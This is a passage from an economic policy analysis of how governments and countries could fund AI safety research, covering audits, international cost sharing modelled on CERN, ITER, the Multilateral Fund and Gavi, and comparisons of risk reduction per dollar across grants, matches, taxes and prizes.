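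Outside auditors can check what publications don't reveal, such as whether a computing job was really a safety experiment. Audits discourage developers from relabeling other work as safety research only if the penalties are large enough. Under a 20% credit, a developer gains $20m by relabeling $100m of other work. If auditors catch one false claim in four, cheating remains profitable on average unless a developer who is caught must repay the $20m and also pay a fine of at least $60m. If auditors caught half, a $20m fine on top of repayment would be enough.

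The public should see the results as well. Gan notes that the White House Accord, under which six companies agreed to outside audits, doesn't require them to publish what the auditors find. A government that pays for research can make publication a condition of its grants.

For smaller grants, the best check is to follow the applicants who were rejected. The UK's Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. If 15 of those projects went ahead anyway, that would suggest at least a third of the funded projects might have happened without the grant. The share could be higher, since the funded proposals were presumably stronger and more attractive to other donors.

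The funder can also compare what funded and rejected applicants produced. Looking only at applicants just above and just below the cut-off, as Howell did for energy grants, makes the groups more alike. Choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't rank against each other makes the comparison fairer still. Rejected applicants may benefit from the winners' published findings, which would make the grants look less effective than they were.

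One round of grants is too small for firm conclusions. Suppose 60% of funded teams and 40% of rejected teams produce a method that others use. With 20 teams in each group, that difference could easily be luck. The funder would need about 95 teams in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, so it should keep the same records over several rounds and combine them. There are too few leading developers for such a comparison, so a funder has to rely on their accounts and the auditors.

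## Sharing the cost between countries

Free-riding between countries reduces safety research by an amount that depends mainly on how much the largest country has to lose. One large country acting alone might fund most of the research the world needs, whereas a world of small countries would fund very little.

### What one country would pay for alone

In the two-developer example, a catastrophe would cost the world $50tn, and the best total for safety research is $96.6bn. Suppose one country would bear a quarter of the loss, or $12,500bn. The formula used earlier for the developers also gives the total this country wants:

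*X* = ln(12,500 · 0.1 · 0.5 · 0.05) / 0.05 = $68.8bn

The country would pay the whole amount itself if nobody else did. Compared with leaving research to the developers, this lowers its own expected loss by $480bn and the rest of the world's by $1.44tn, though the rest of the world pays nothing. Once this country has paid, no country with a smaller stake has a selfish reason to add more.

The last column of the table shows what the world would gain by raising the total to $96.6bn, after subtracting the cost of the extra research.

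| Largest country's share of the loss | Research it would fund alone | Catastrophe probability | Net gain from raising the total to $96.6bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $82.7bn | 5.08% | $6bn |
| 25% | $68.8bn | 5.16% | $32bn |
| 10% | $50.5bn | 5.4% | $134bn |
| 1% | $4.5bn | 9.0% | $1.9tn |

A hundred equal countries would fund no more research than the two developers do by themselves, so the countries badly need an agreement. If one country has a quarter of the stake, an agreement is still worth having but adds little to what that country would do anyway. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for states that gain enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do.

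### Why the others may refuse a proportional share

The large country might ask other countries to pay in proportion to what they have at stake. They would then pay $72.4bn of the $96.6bn. But if they paid nothing, the large country would still fund $68.8bn of research. The other countries would therefore be paying $72.4bn only to lower the probability from 5.16% to 5.04%, which is worth $45bn to them.

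The large country would gain $15bn from the same improvement, so it would pay up to $83.8bn for the full program. Both sides therefore gain if the other countries contribute between $12.7bn and $45bn. A larger contribution might be fairer, but the large country could get it only by threatening to cut its own research, which would hurt its own citizens if it followed through.

Bargaining is harder between two large countries. If each would bear a quarter of the loss, both want a total of $68.8bn and would accept any split that reaches it. A country that commits to paying only $10bn leaves the other to pay the remaining $58.8bn. Each therefore has a reason to promise little and wait for the other to pay, which could delay the research for years. The United States and China may be in roughly this position.

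Relying on one country to pay is also less adequate when research is expensive. If each dollar of research were only a fifth as productive, the country with a quarter of the stake would spend $183bn, while the best total would be $322bn. An agreement would then be worth $161bn instead of $32bn.

A country can fund safety research, but it cannot make developers elsewhere adopt the results, and adoption depends on the least careful of them. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting separately may race each other and lose part of the benefit.

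### CERN: shares based on national income

Member states have jointly funded CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, since 1954. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) sets members' contributions in proportion to their average net national income over three recent years. The governing council revises the shares every three years by a two-thirds majority. It can also cap a country's share or reduce it in special circumstances, such as low income per person.

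For 2026, CERN lists contributions of CHF 1.23bn from its 25 member states. Germany pays 20.4%, the United Kingdom 15.1% and France 13.0%. Estonia pays less than 0.2% but has one vote on the council, the same as Germany. A member loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for this year and last year combined. The council can make an exception if the country can't pay for reasons beyond its control.

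Members also track what they get back. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and Statuses* divides each country's share of supply contracts by its share of the budget. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 8% of the contracts scores 0.8, and CERN classes any score below 1 as "poorly balanced". A safety fund would probably face similar demands to spend money in the countries that provided it, even when the best researchers were elsewhere.

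CERN has kept its members together for decades, but its steady budget doesn't pay for every new project. Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that CERN must still seek political support and money for its next large accelerator.

At CERN, a country that joins late must help pay for equipment the other members have already bought, and its payment reduces their contributions. A country therefore saves less by waiting for others to build something. This is the CERN rule most worth copying, and an AI safety fund could use it for shared computing centers.

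CERN's rule on secrecy would not suit AI safety research. CERN's convention excludes work for military requirements and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Some AI safety research tests whether a model could help build a weapon, and publishing all the details could help people misuse the model.

### ITER: contributions in kind

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to ITER, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1%. Members deliver about nine tenths of their contributions as finished parts, systems or buildings, which they order from industry through separate national agencies.

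The central organization still needs cash. ITER's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) records €386m in cash contributions and €216m in kind for that year. All seven members have seats on the council that sets the overall budget and appoints the director-general.

The project has suffered long delays. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) reports that the project originally planned to begin experiments in 2020 at a total cost of $10bn. The plan announced in July 2024 puts full operation in 2039, and the cost has risen by $10.4bn. Shared funding didn't cause all of this. For example, replacing the reactor's inner wall material added about $1bn.

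Dividing the work between countries made ITER harder to manage. *ITER—Is It a Model for International Scientific Cooperation?* (2015) argues that the director-general was responsible for everything but couldn't control the national agencies, any of which could block a decision. Every part also has to fit parts made in other countries, so changing one can require changes to many others.

Management has since improved. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Managing Complexity in Highly Coupled First-of-a-Kind Megaprojects* reports that the project's schedule index, the ratio of completed work to planned work, was about 0.6 before 2023 and has been above 1 since. ITER (2025) also reports being slightly ahead of schedule and under budget, but it measures both against the 2024 plan, which had already postponed the dates.

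Rivalry between ITER's members hasn't ended the project either. Representatives of all seven, including the United States, China and Russia, attended its council meeting in June (ITER, 2026).

A safety fund could adopt ITER's rule that every member receives all the results, however little it pays. One country's use of a finding doesn't leave less of it for the others, so there is no reason to divide findings in proportion to contributions.

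A cost-sharing agreement should avoid giving each country a fixed part of the research to deliver. ARIA, the UK research agency, had to change the plan for its AI program within about two years, and seven national agencies with signed contracts would find such a change much harder. Compute is an exception, because a country could supply hours on a standard type of chip without controlling what researchers did with them.

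### The Multilateral Fund: paying the added cost

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Since 1991 its Multilateral Fund has paid the "agreed incremental costs" of developing countries, meaning what compliance costs them beyond what they would have spent anyway. Suppose a refrigerator factory needs new equipment, which costs $7m if the factory keeps using the harmful chemicals and $10m if it stops. The fund would pay the $3m difference.

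Richer countries contribute according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which is based largely on national income and caps any one country's share at 22%. They agreed on a budget of $965m for 2024–2026. Developed and developing countries each hold seven of the fourteen seats on the fund's executive committee. If the committee can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither payers nor recipients can outvote the other side.

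The world has since stopped producing nearly all of the chemicals the protocol originally set out to eliminate. The fund is only part of the reason, because developing countries also had more time to comply and the protocol restricts trade with countries outside it.

Paying the added cost of safety methods could also help them spread. Suppose a developer in a poorer country spends $200m a year on compute, and a proven safeguard would raise this by 3%. A fund could pay the extra $6m a year, and an auditor could check that the safeguard was running.

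The fund's division of countries into payers and recipients fits AI poorly. China counts as a developing country under the protocol and has received more from the fund than any other country, but it is one of the two leading powers in AI. An AI fund would have to base payments on current income, and perhaps on how much advanced compute each country has, and update them regularly.

### Gavi: spending future pledges today

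Gavi, the alliance that ran the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, buys vaccines for poorer countries. Governments and charities pledge money for about five years at a time. Recipient countries pay part of the cost, and their share grows as they become richer, until they pay the full cost. Donors, recipient governments, UN agencies, vaccine makers and independent members have seats on the board.

Gavi says it has helped to vaccinate more than a billion children since 2000, but its income depends on its donors' politics. It sought $11.9bn for 2026–2030 but had a little over $9bn after its pledging summit in June 2025. The United States said it would stop contributing.

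A related body, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation, makes some of Gavi's funding more dependable. Donors sign legally binding promises to pay the facility over many years. The facility sells bonds backed by those promises, gives Gavi the proceeds and repays investors as the donors' money arrives.

Suppose donors promise $100m a year for twenty years and the facility can borrow at 4%. The promises are worth

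100 · (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) / 0.04 = $1,359m

today. The facility would raise somewhat less, because it needs a reserve in case a donor doesn't pay on time. The donors eventually pay $2bn, of which about $640m covers interest.

Binding pledges would suit safety research well because research groups need steady funding. Borrowing against the pledges is worth the interest only if early research provides much more protection than later research and there are enough good projects to fund.

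Gavi gradually withdraws support from countries as they grow richer, an approach that suits AI less well. A richer country can afford its own vaccines and has good reason to buy them. But it may also be able to build large data centers, and if its developers are reluctant to pay for safeguards, ending support would remove their incentive to adopt them just as the developers became more dangerous.

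### What exists for AI

AI safety has no institution comparable to these four. Most international bodies on the subject exchange information or write standards, and they handle very little money.

| Body or plan | Who takes part | Shared money for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No common research fund that is publicly known |
| Alignment Project | The UK, with other governments, charities and companies | £27m |
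| *International AI Safety Report* | Experts from about 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Reviews existing research instead of funding new work |
| "CERN for AI" | Depends on the proposal | None for a joint safety laboratory so far |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | None announced |

The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the group took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

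The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science produces shared guidance on testing, such as *Best Practice* (2026) on automated evaluation of language models. The guidance helps countries understand each other's tests, but each institute in the network relies on its own government for money. The US institute also has its own priorities, and its parent agency, NIST (2026), says it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

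The Alignment Project is the clearest case of a research program funded with money from several countries. Its £27m is small by the standards of international science. CERN's members pay more than thirty times that amount every year.

People use "CERN for AI" to describe different plans, including the joint safety project that *International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes and the European Commission's February 2025 plan to raise €20bn for very large AI data centers. The Commission's plan could pay for much more compute than any current safety program, but its main purpose is to help European companies and scientists build advanced AI. Governments should therefore check what a "CERN for AI" would work on before counting their contributions as safety spending.

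Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Talks like these could lead to joint research or an agreement on the speed of AI development, but they don't yet provide money for research.

### What rivals can fund together

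The two governments with the most to lose from an AI catastrophe also have the most reason to distrust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four dangers of joint work: it could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival a chance to commit sabotage. The table summarizes the paper's discussion of four research areas.

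| Area | Main dangers | What rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying claims about AI systems | Revealing chip designs or data center security; hidden flaws that let a country fake compliance | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders to find flaws |
| Shared protocols and standards | Countries may push for standards that favor their own companies | Write down methods that all sides already know |
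| Shared software and compute | A rival may use them for capability research or tamper with them | Share testing software before sharing chips |
| Evaluations | Revealing weapons knowledge or ways to get more out of a model | Test for false or biased answers, not for cyberattacks |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas less challenging than the other two, but they don't advise against cooperating on any of them. They base this judgment on argument and historical cases rather than on data about how often joint projects leak secrets.

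Verification seems the best place for rivals to start sharing costs. If the United States or China alone designed a device to measure how much compute a data center uses, the other might suspect a hidden flaw. Building it together would give both a reason to trust it. Any agreement to slow AI development would need such tools, since neither country would accept a limit it couldn't check.

Countries have cooperated despite more dangerous rivalries. The United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments on verifying nuclear tests. In the early 1960s, the United States also shared the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The locks could be explained without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. An AI safeguard is a good candidate for sharing if it can be explained without revealing how the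 underlying system works and if a rival's use of it makes the sharing country safer.

Evaluations are harder to share because testers try to find the most a model can do, and the techniques they use may also make a rival's model more useful. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, improved its results on many tasks. A detailed test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone who wants to build a model that has it.

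Alignment methods aren't among the four areas. Some, like RLHF, also make models more capable, so a leading country is reluctant to share them with a rival. But rivals can still fund the work separately in pursuit of common goals. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, and use collaboration for countries working together. The United States and China could each promise $1bn a year for their own researchers and publish whatever is safe to publish. This avoids much of the risk of sabotage and secret-sharing, though each country would still need to check that the other's $1bn was new money and went to safety.

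Academics already cooperate more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook the UK as the country whose researchers most often wrote AI safety papers with Americans, and it remained so in the later years with complete data. Most American safety papers still had no foreign co-author. Small grants for joint papers on unclassified topics would support existing relationships without waiting for a treaty.

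### Should countries that don't pay get access?

CERN can require payment for membership partly because physicists need its accelerators. A fund for AI safety could try something similar by sharing its findings only with countries that contribute. This would reduce free-riding, but withholding a safety method from other countries can endanger the contributors too.

Suppose each of the two developers accounts for half of the danger, and one of them works in a small country that would bear 1% of the loss. The other countries fund the full $96.6bn of research but withhold the findings from the small country because it didn't pay its share of about $1bn. The small country won't repeat the research on its own, since the first billion dollars spent would be worth only $625m to it. The probability of catastrophe is then 7.5%, compared with 5.04% if the findings were shared, and the world's expected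 loss is $1.24tn higher.

If the excluded country instead bore a quarter of the loss, it would spend $55bn repeating existing research. The probability would be 5.2%, so exclusion would mainly waste money. In both cases the paying countries would be better off sharing the findings, so a threat to withhold them is hard to believe.

A fund can still reward countries that pay by reserving scarce benefits for members, such as board seats, computing time and most of its research contracts. It could also suspend the vote of a member that fell behind on its payments, as CERN does. Poorer countries could pay a reduced fee or nothing. These rules would not prevent developers from using published safety methods.

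Some findings should stay restricted because they would help attackers or make AI much more powerful. Access to them should depend on who can be trusted, not on who has paid. Blomquist and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries or selective disclosure, which could let a developer use a safeguard without seeing all its technical details.

The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions suggest a stronger penalty. Countries that produce advanced chips could refuse to sell them to countries whose developers won't adopt basic safeguards. Unlike withholding safety findings, this would make it harder for careless developers to build dangerous systems. It would work only if the main chip producers agreed, and a country that feared being cut off would have more reason to make its own chips.

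## Comparing risk reduction per dollar

To compare a grant, a match and a tax, a government needs a common unit. A natural one is the percentage-point reduction in the probability of catastrophe per billion dollars of cost. A $2bn program that lowers the probability from 9.0% to 8.8% achieves a reduction of 0.1 points per billion dollars.

Risk reduction is harder to estimate than cost, but cost is difficult too, because a policy that requires little government spending can still be expensive for everyone else.

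### Whose dollars count

A law that made the two developers in the example spend $18.3bn on safety research would cost them an extra $13.9bn and the treasury almost nothing, so counting only public money would make regulation look almost free. Tsoy finds that strict minimum safety levels for everyday errors reduce the profits of both the company that provides an AI model and the businesses that use it. Lower profits might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market, and neither effect would show up in a government's accounts.

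Grants have the opposite problem. In the example, $4.5bn of the $10bn grant only replaces the developers' own spending. Society doesn't lose that money, though, because the developers still have it.

Climate economists have had the same difficulty. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) studies 96 American policy changes and finds that the literature uses "cost per ton" of carbon dioxide in three different ways. Rebates for efficient appliances cost −$2 a ton if you count the resources used, because lower energy bills more than repay the higher purchase price. They cost $474 a ton if you count government spending, because many people who claimed the rebate would have bought the appliance anyway.

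Hahn and colleagues prefer to add up a policy's benefits to everyone and divide by its net cost to the government. By this measure, subsidies for wind power return $5.87 per dollar and subsidies for electric cars $1.45. One of the older measures, social cost per ton, ranks electric cars ahead of wind power.

### The policies side by side

The table compares policies from earlier sections on two measures. The last column divides the reduction in risk by the cost of all the added research, whoever pays for it.

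| Policy | Cost to the government | Fall in catastrophe probability | Points per $1bn of public money | Points per $1bn of added research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn grant, developers cut back | $10bn | 1.0 points | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| $10bn grant, developers don't cut back | $10bn | 1.6 points | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% match | $9.2bn | 2.0 points | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 20% credit on added research only | $0.9bn | 0.8 points | 0.90 | 0.18 |
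| 99% subsidy | $95.6bn | 4.0 points | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Legal minimum of $18.3bn | Almost none | 2.0 points | Not meaningful | 0.14 |
| Tax that halves the pace of capability research | None, raises revenue | 4.0 points | Not meaningful | Not meaningful |

The match costs slightly less than the grant and removes about twice as much risk as the grant does when developers cut back. The grant removes more risk per dollar of added research, but only because the match pays for more research and each additional billion reduces risk by less.

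Size differences also explain most of the gap between the tax credit and the 99% subsidy. When the developers spend $4.5bn, the next $1bn of research lowers risk by about 0.20 points. At $18.3bn it lowers risk by 0.10 points, and at $96.6bn by only 0.002. A small program that pays for the best projects will nearly always reduce risk more per dollar, on average, than a large one.

The ratio helps to divide a fixed budget between policies of similar size, but not to decide how large the budget should be. A government that chose by the ratio alone would fund only the credit. A catastrophe in this example costs the world $50tn, so each percentage point of risk removed is worth $500bn. The 99% subsidy has the worst ratio of the subsidies, yet it removes risk worth nearly $2tn for $92bn of added research.

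Neither ratio suits the tax, because its main cost is the delay to useful AI. Removing four points of risk is worth $2tn, so the tax is worth having on its own only if the delay costs less than about $2tn. The delay would have to cost less than $28bn for the tax to remove risk as cheaply as the match does per dollar of added research. If the delay cost $500bn, the tax would have a much worse ratio than the match but would still leave the world $1.5tn better off.

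### What it costs to raise a dollar

The government has to raise the money for grants, and most taxes discourage something useful, such as work or investment, so society loses more than the treasury collects. The marginal cost of public funds is the total loss to society from raising one more dollar. If raising another $1bn in tax also makes people lose $300m because they work less, that cost is $1.30 per dollar.

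The cost to society of raising a dollar depends on the tax. In estimates that Hahn and colleagues cite, recent changes to the top American income tax rate cost between $1.20 and $2 per dollar raised. For most taxes on polluting fuels, the estimated cost is below $0.70, because cleaner air and lower emissions offset part of what taxpayers lose.

This cost makes grants look worse when they displace developers' own spending. Suppose raising a dollar costs society $1.50. The $10bn grant that leads developers to cut back then costs society $5.5bn for the added research and $5bn for the damage the taxes do, a total of $10.5bn. Per $1bn of cost to society, that grant removes 0.09 points, the grant without displacement removes 0.10 and the match removes 0.11. This reverses the order in the table's last column. If raising a dollar costs $1.20 instead, the three policies are almost equal.

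The cost of raising money has much less effect on whether to fund research at all. In the example, the $10bn grant is worth about $49 to the world for every public dollar, even when developers cut back. If the government paid for all research and each dollar cost society $1.50 to raise, the best total spending on research would fall from $96.6bn to $88.5bn, and the catastrophe probability would rise only from 5.04% to 5.06%. The cost of raising money would matter more in deciding whether to fund a program that barely broke even.

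Like a fuel tax, a capability tax could raise money at very low cost to society if it reduced a danger, but it could also increase the danger. The 20% compute tax described earlier raised $10bn but increased the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Before the government spends the revenue, society loses more than $25 for every dollar raised. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, too, a higher price for compute can either raise or lower the risk, so no single figure for a compute tax would be safe to use.

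### Prizes and the cost of a real solution

For prizes, a better starting point is the cost per working solution. In the earlier contest with $1m prizes, each working solution cost $2.8m in prize money with one check and $1.4m with two. If the second check cost $200,000 for each of the 28 entries that passed the first, the two-check total would be about $1.9m per working solution.

These figures depend heavily on the share of entries that are real solutions. If only one in a hundred were, each real solution would cost about $21m in prize money with one check and $5m with two.

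Grants to the same 100 teams might cost the government no more than a prize. If each team needed $200,000 and 10 succeeded, the government would pay $20m, or $2m per real solution, though it would still have to find out which solutions worked. With a prize, the teams would spend the same $20m themselves, and most would never get their money back. The government would not pay for the failed attempts, but they would still use up people's time and compute.

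In the two-developer example, $10bn of prizes reduces risk by about 0.05 points per $1bn of public money if 74% of the winning solutions are real, but doesn't reduce it if only 36% are.

### When the ranking changes

The results depend on two unknown figures: *a*, the productivity of research, and *f*, the share of the risk that research can remove. The next table varies them one at a time, assuming a $10bn grant and developers who are free to cut back.

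| *a* | *f* | Catastrophe probability without a policy | Grant, points per public $1bn | 50% match, points per public $1bn | Tax that halves the pace, total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 9.0% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 4.0 points |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 0.09 | No research | 5.0 points |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 7.0% | 0.02 | 0.12 | 2.5 points |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 10.0% | 0.08 | No research | 5.0 points |
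| 0.05 | 0.9 | 5.0% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 points |

The match works best when developers already have a good reason to fund some research. When research is unproductive or can remove little of the risk, they won't pay even half the cost, so the match achieves nothing. A grant still works in those cases because developers don't have to contribute.

The grant does worst when research is most promising. When *f* is 0.9, developers would spend $16.2bn on their own, so a $10bn grant only replaces their money. The tax also does badly in this case. It would be worthwhile only if the delay cost less than about $250bn, compared with a limit of $2.5tn when *f* is 0.2.

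A government could use the match to learn something about *a* and *f*. If developers accept it, research is productive enough for them to share the cost. If they refuse, the government has spent very little and can move the money to grants. A refusal isn't conclusive, though, because a developer might just not want auditors to see its accounts.

### What climate policy suggests

Nobody has compared these instruments using real data on AI. The closest comparison comes from climate policy. *Environmental and technology policies for climate mitigation* (Fischer and Newell, 2008) compares six ways to cut carbon dioxide from American power stations. The results come from a model fitted to electricity industry data, so they are simulated rather than measured.

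The model has two stages. In the first, which lasts five years, companies do research and gain experience with renewable energy. This makes renewable energy cheaper in the second stage, which lasts twenty years. Fischer and Newell set each policy at the level needed to cut emissions by 4.8%, the cut that a price of $7 per ton achieves. They compare the policies' costs to society, leaving out the benefits to the climate.

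| Policy used alone | Cost relative to the emissions price |
|---|---|
| Price on emissions | 1.0 |
| Limit on average emissions per unit of electricity | 1.4 |
| Tax on electricity from fossil fuels | 1.6 |
| Required share of renewable electricity | 2.0 |
| Subsidy for renewable electricity | 2.5 |
| Subsidy for renewable energy research | 12.5 |

The research subsidy is expensive because it gives nobody a reason to burn less coal or save electricity now. Emissions fall by only 0.4% in the first stage, so nearly all of the reduction has to come later, from renewable energy cheap enough to compete without other support. To achieve that, the government has to pay 88% of research costs, and research grows about fortyfold. The subsidy remains the most expensive policy in every variation tested, costing 3.5 to 44 times as much as the emissions price.

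A mix of policies is the cheapest. With a 50% research subsidy and a small subsidy for renewable electricity, an emissions price of $4.50 is enough for the same 4.8% cut. Society then gains $0.04bn a year, compared with a loss of $0.24bn from the emissions price alone.

The research subsidy produces most of that saving. By itself, the 50% subsidy would leave society $0.20bn a year better off but cut emissions by only 1.4%. It is therefore good value for correcting research spillovers, but very poor value as a government's only policy for cutting emissions. The later *Environmental and Technology Policy Options in the Electricity Sector* (Fischer, Newell and Preonas, 2014) also finds that an emissions price is the most cost-effective single policy, and calls technology policies "very poor substitutes" for it.

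The climate model's results are not evidence that a subsidy for AI safety research costs twelve times as much as a capability tax. The model's best-performing policy charges for the harm itself, which is possible because people can measure carbon dioxide. A charge on compute is more like the tax on all fossil-fuel electricity, which treats coal and the cleaner natural gas alike. The compute charge is probably worse than that tax, because safety research also uses compute.

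Timing may matter even more. Power stations emit carbon dioxide every year, so waiting for research to produce results means missing cheap early reductions. If most of the danger from AI comes from systems that don't exist yet, waiting three years for research may sacrifice little risk reduction. If those systems arrive next year, research compares much less favorably with climate policy.

Renewable energy research reduces emissions only by making an alternative to fossil fuels cheaper, whereas a safety method can make a dangerous system less dangerous. Fischer and Newell study moderate emissions cuts from gradual improvements. They think research might matter more for breakthroughs and deep cuts, which is closer to what AI safety needs. However, their model has no race between companies, and Gan's results suggest that racing would cancel part of the benefit of a safety subsidy.

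The advantage of a mix doesn't transfer automatically either. Suppose the government in the two-developer example wants a catastrophe probability of 5.5%. Research alone would achieve this with total spending of $46bn. If a mild tax reduced the starting risk from 10% to 8%, $20bn of research would be enough. The tax would save $26bn in research spending, so the mix is cheaper only if the delay it causes costs less than that. For a target below 5%, however, the government would have to slow development as well, because research can remove at most half of the starting risk.

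### Published estimates for AI safety

A few people have tried to estimate how much risk actual spending on AI safety removes. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) gives one of the most explicit calculations, written a few years before it was published. The calculation divides the AI safety field's total cost by the total risk it has removed.

The cost is the number of people (300 to 10,000) multiplied by their annual cost ($70,000 to $150,000) and the length of their careers so far (3 to 7 years). For example, 1,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years would cost $500m. If they had lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points, each hundredth of a point would have cost $25m, close to the calculation's median of $27m. The median equals about 0.37 points per $1bn.

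The final estimate ranges from $1.8m to $1.25bn per hundredth of a point, a factor of about 700. Most of this uncertainty comes from the risk removed, which NunoSempere puts between 0.01 and 2 points. NunoSempere reasons that the effect is "not completely insignificant" but surely below 5 points, and takes 2 as a reasonable upper limit, without using data on accidents or safety methods. SoGive, which commissioned the work, thought the risk removed and the cost per person could both be higher.

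The calculation has other weaknesses. It covers the average effect of past work, while a government wants to know what the next billion dollars would achieve. It seems to leave out the large experiments that developers pay for, since $150,000 a year wouldn't cover a salary and much compute. It also counts only benefits. NunoSempere acknowledges that people worried about AI risk helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the field may have done harm by speeding up the AI race.

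The same article collects earlier estimates, including one from a model by the research organization Rethink Priorities. Under the model's default settings, a hypothetical program costing $8bn to $20bn reduces existential risk by 0.6%. NunoSempere converts this to between $1.6m and $4m per hundredth of a percentage point, but that looks like an arithmetic error. If the 0.6% means percentage points, the cost per hundredth of a point is between $133m and $333m.

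Here are the estimates in the same unit, along with two from the earlier discussion of budgets.

| Estimate | Points removed per $1bn | Source of the effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, the AI safety field so far | 0.37 (range 0.008 to 5.6) | Author's judgment |
| Rethink Priorities, hypothetical program | 0.03 to 0.075 | Default settings of a model |
| Shulman and Thornley, program against several catastrophes | At least 0.00025 | Authors' judgment |
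| Jones, first billion in the main case | About 0.00001 | Assumed |

The highest central figure is more than 30,000 times the lowest. Some of the gap exists because the estimates cover different things. Shulman and Thornley give a minimum for a program that mostly targets pandemics, and Jones's curve describes spending on the scale of national income. But the gap also reflects how little anyone knows about how spending affects the risk. The two-developer figures of 0.10 to 0.22 fall inside NunoSempere's range, but this doesn't support them because both rest on guesses.

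People also confuse the cost of reducing risk with the value of reducing it. NunoSempere cites an Open Philanthropy figure of $20bn per hundredth of a percentage point of risk, which is an estimate of the reduction's value. A funder who accepts every project below that price will overpay if other projects offer the same reduction for $30m. NunoSempere gives the example of someone who might value good headphones at $6,000 but should buy them for less than $500.

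A government can choose between some policies without estimating risk. If a grant and a match would pay for the same kind of research, its effect on risk is unknown but the same under both, so the government can compare how much research each public dollar adds. In the two-developer example, the grant adds 55 cents of research per dollar when developers cut back, and the match adds $1.51. Good accounts from the developers would be enough to estimate both figures. Comparing either policy with a tax on capabilities is much harder because it requires knowing how much danger the research and the slowdown would each remove.
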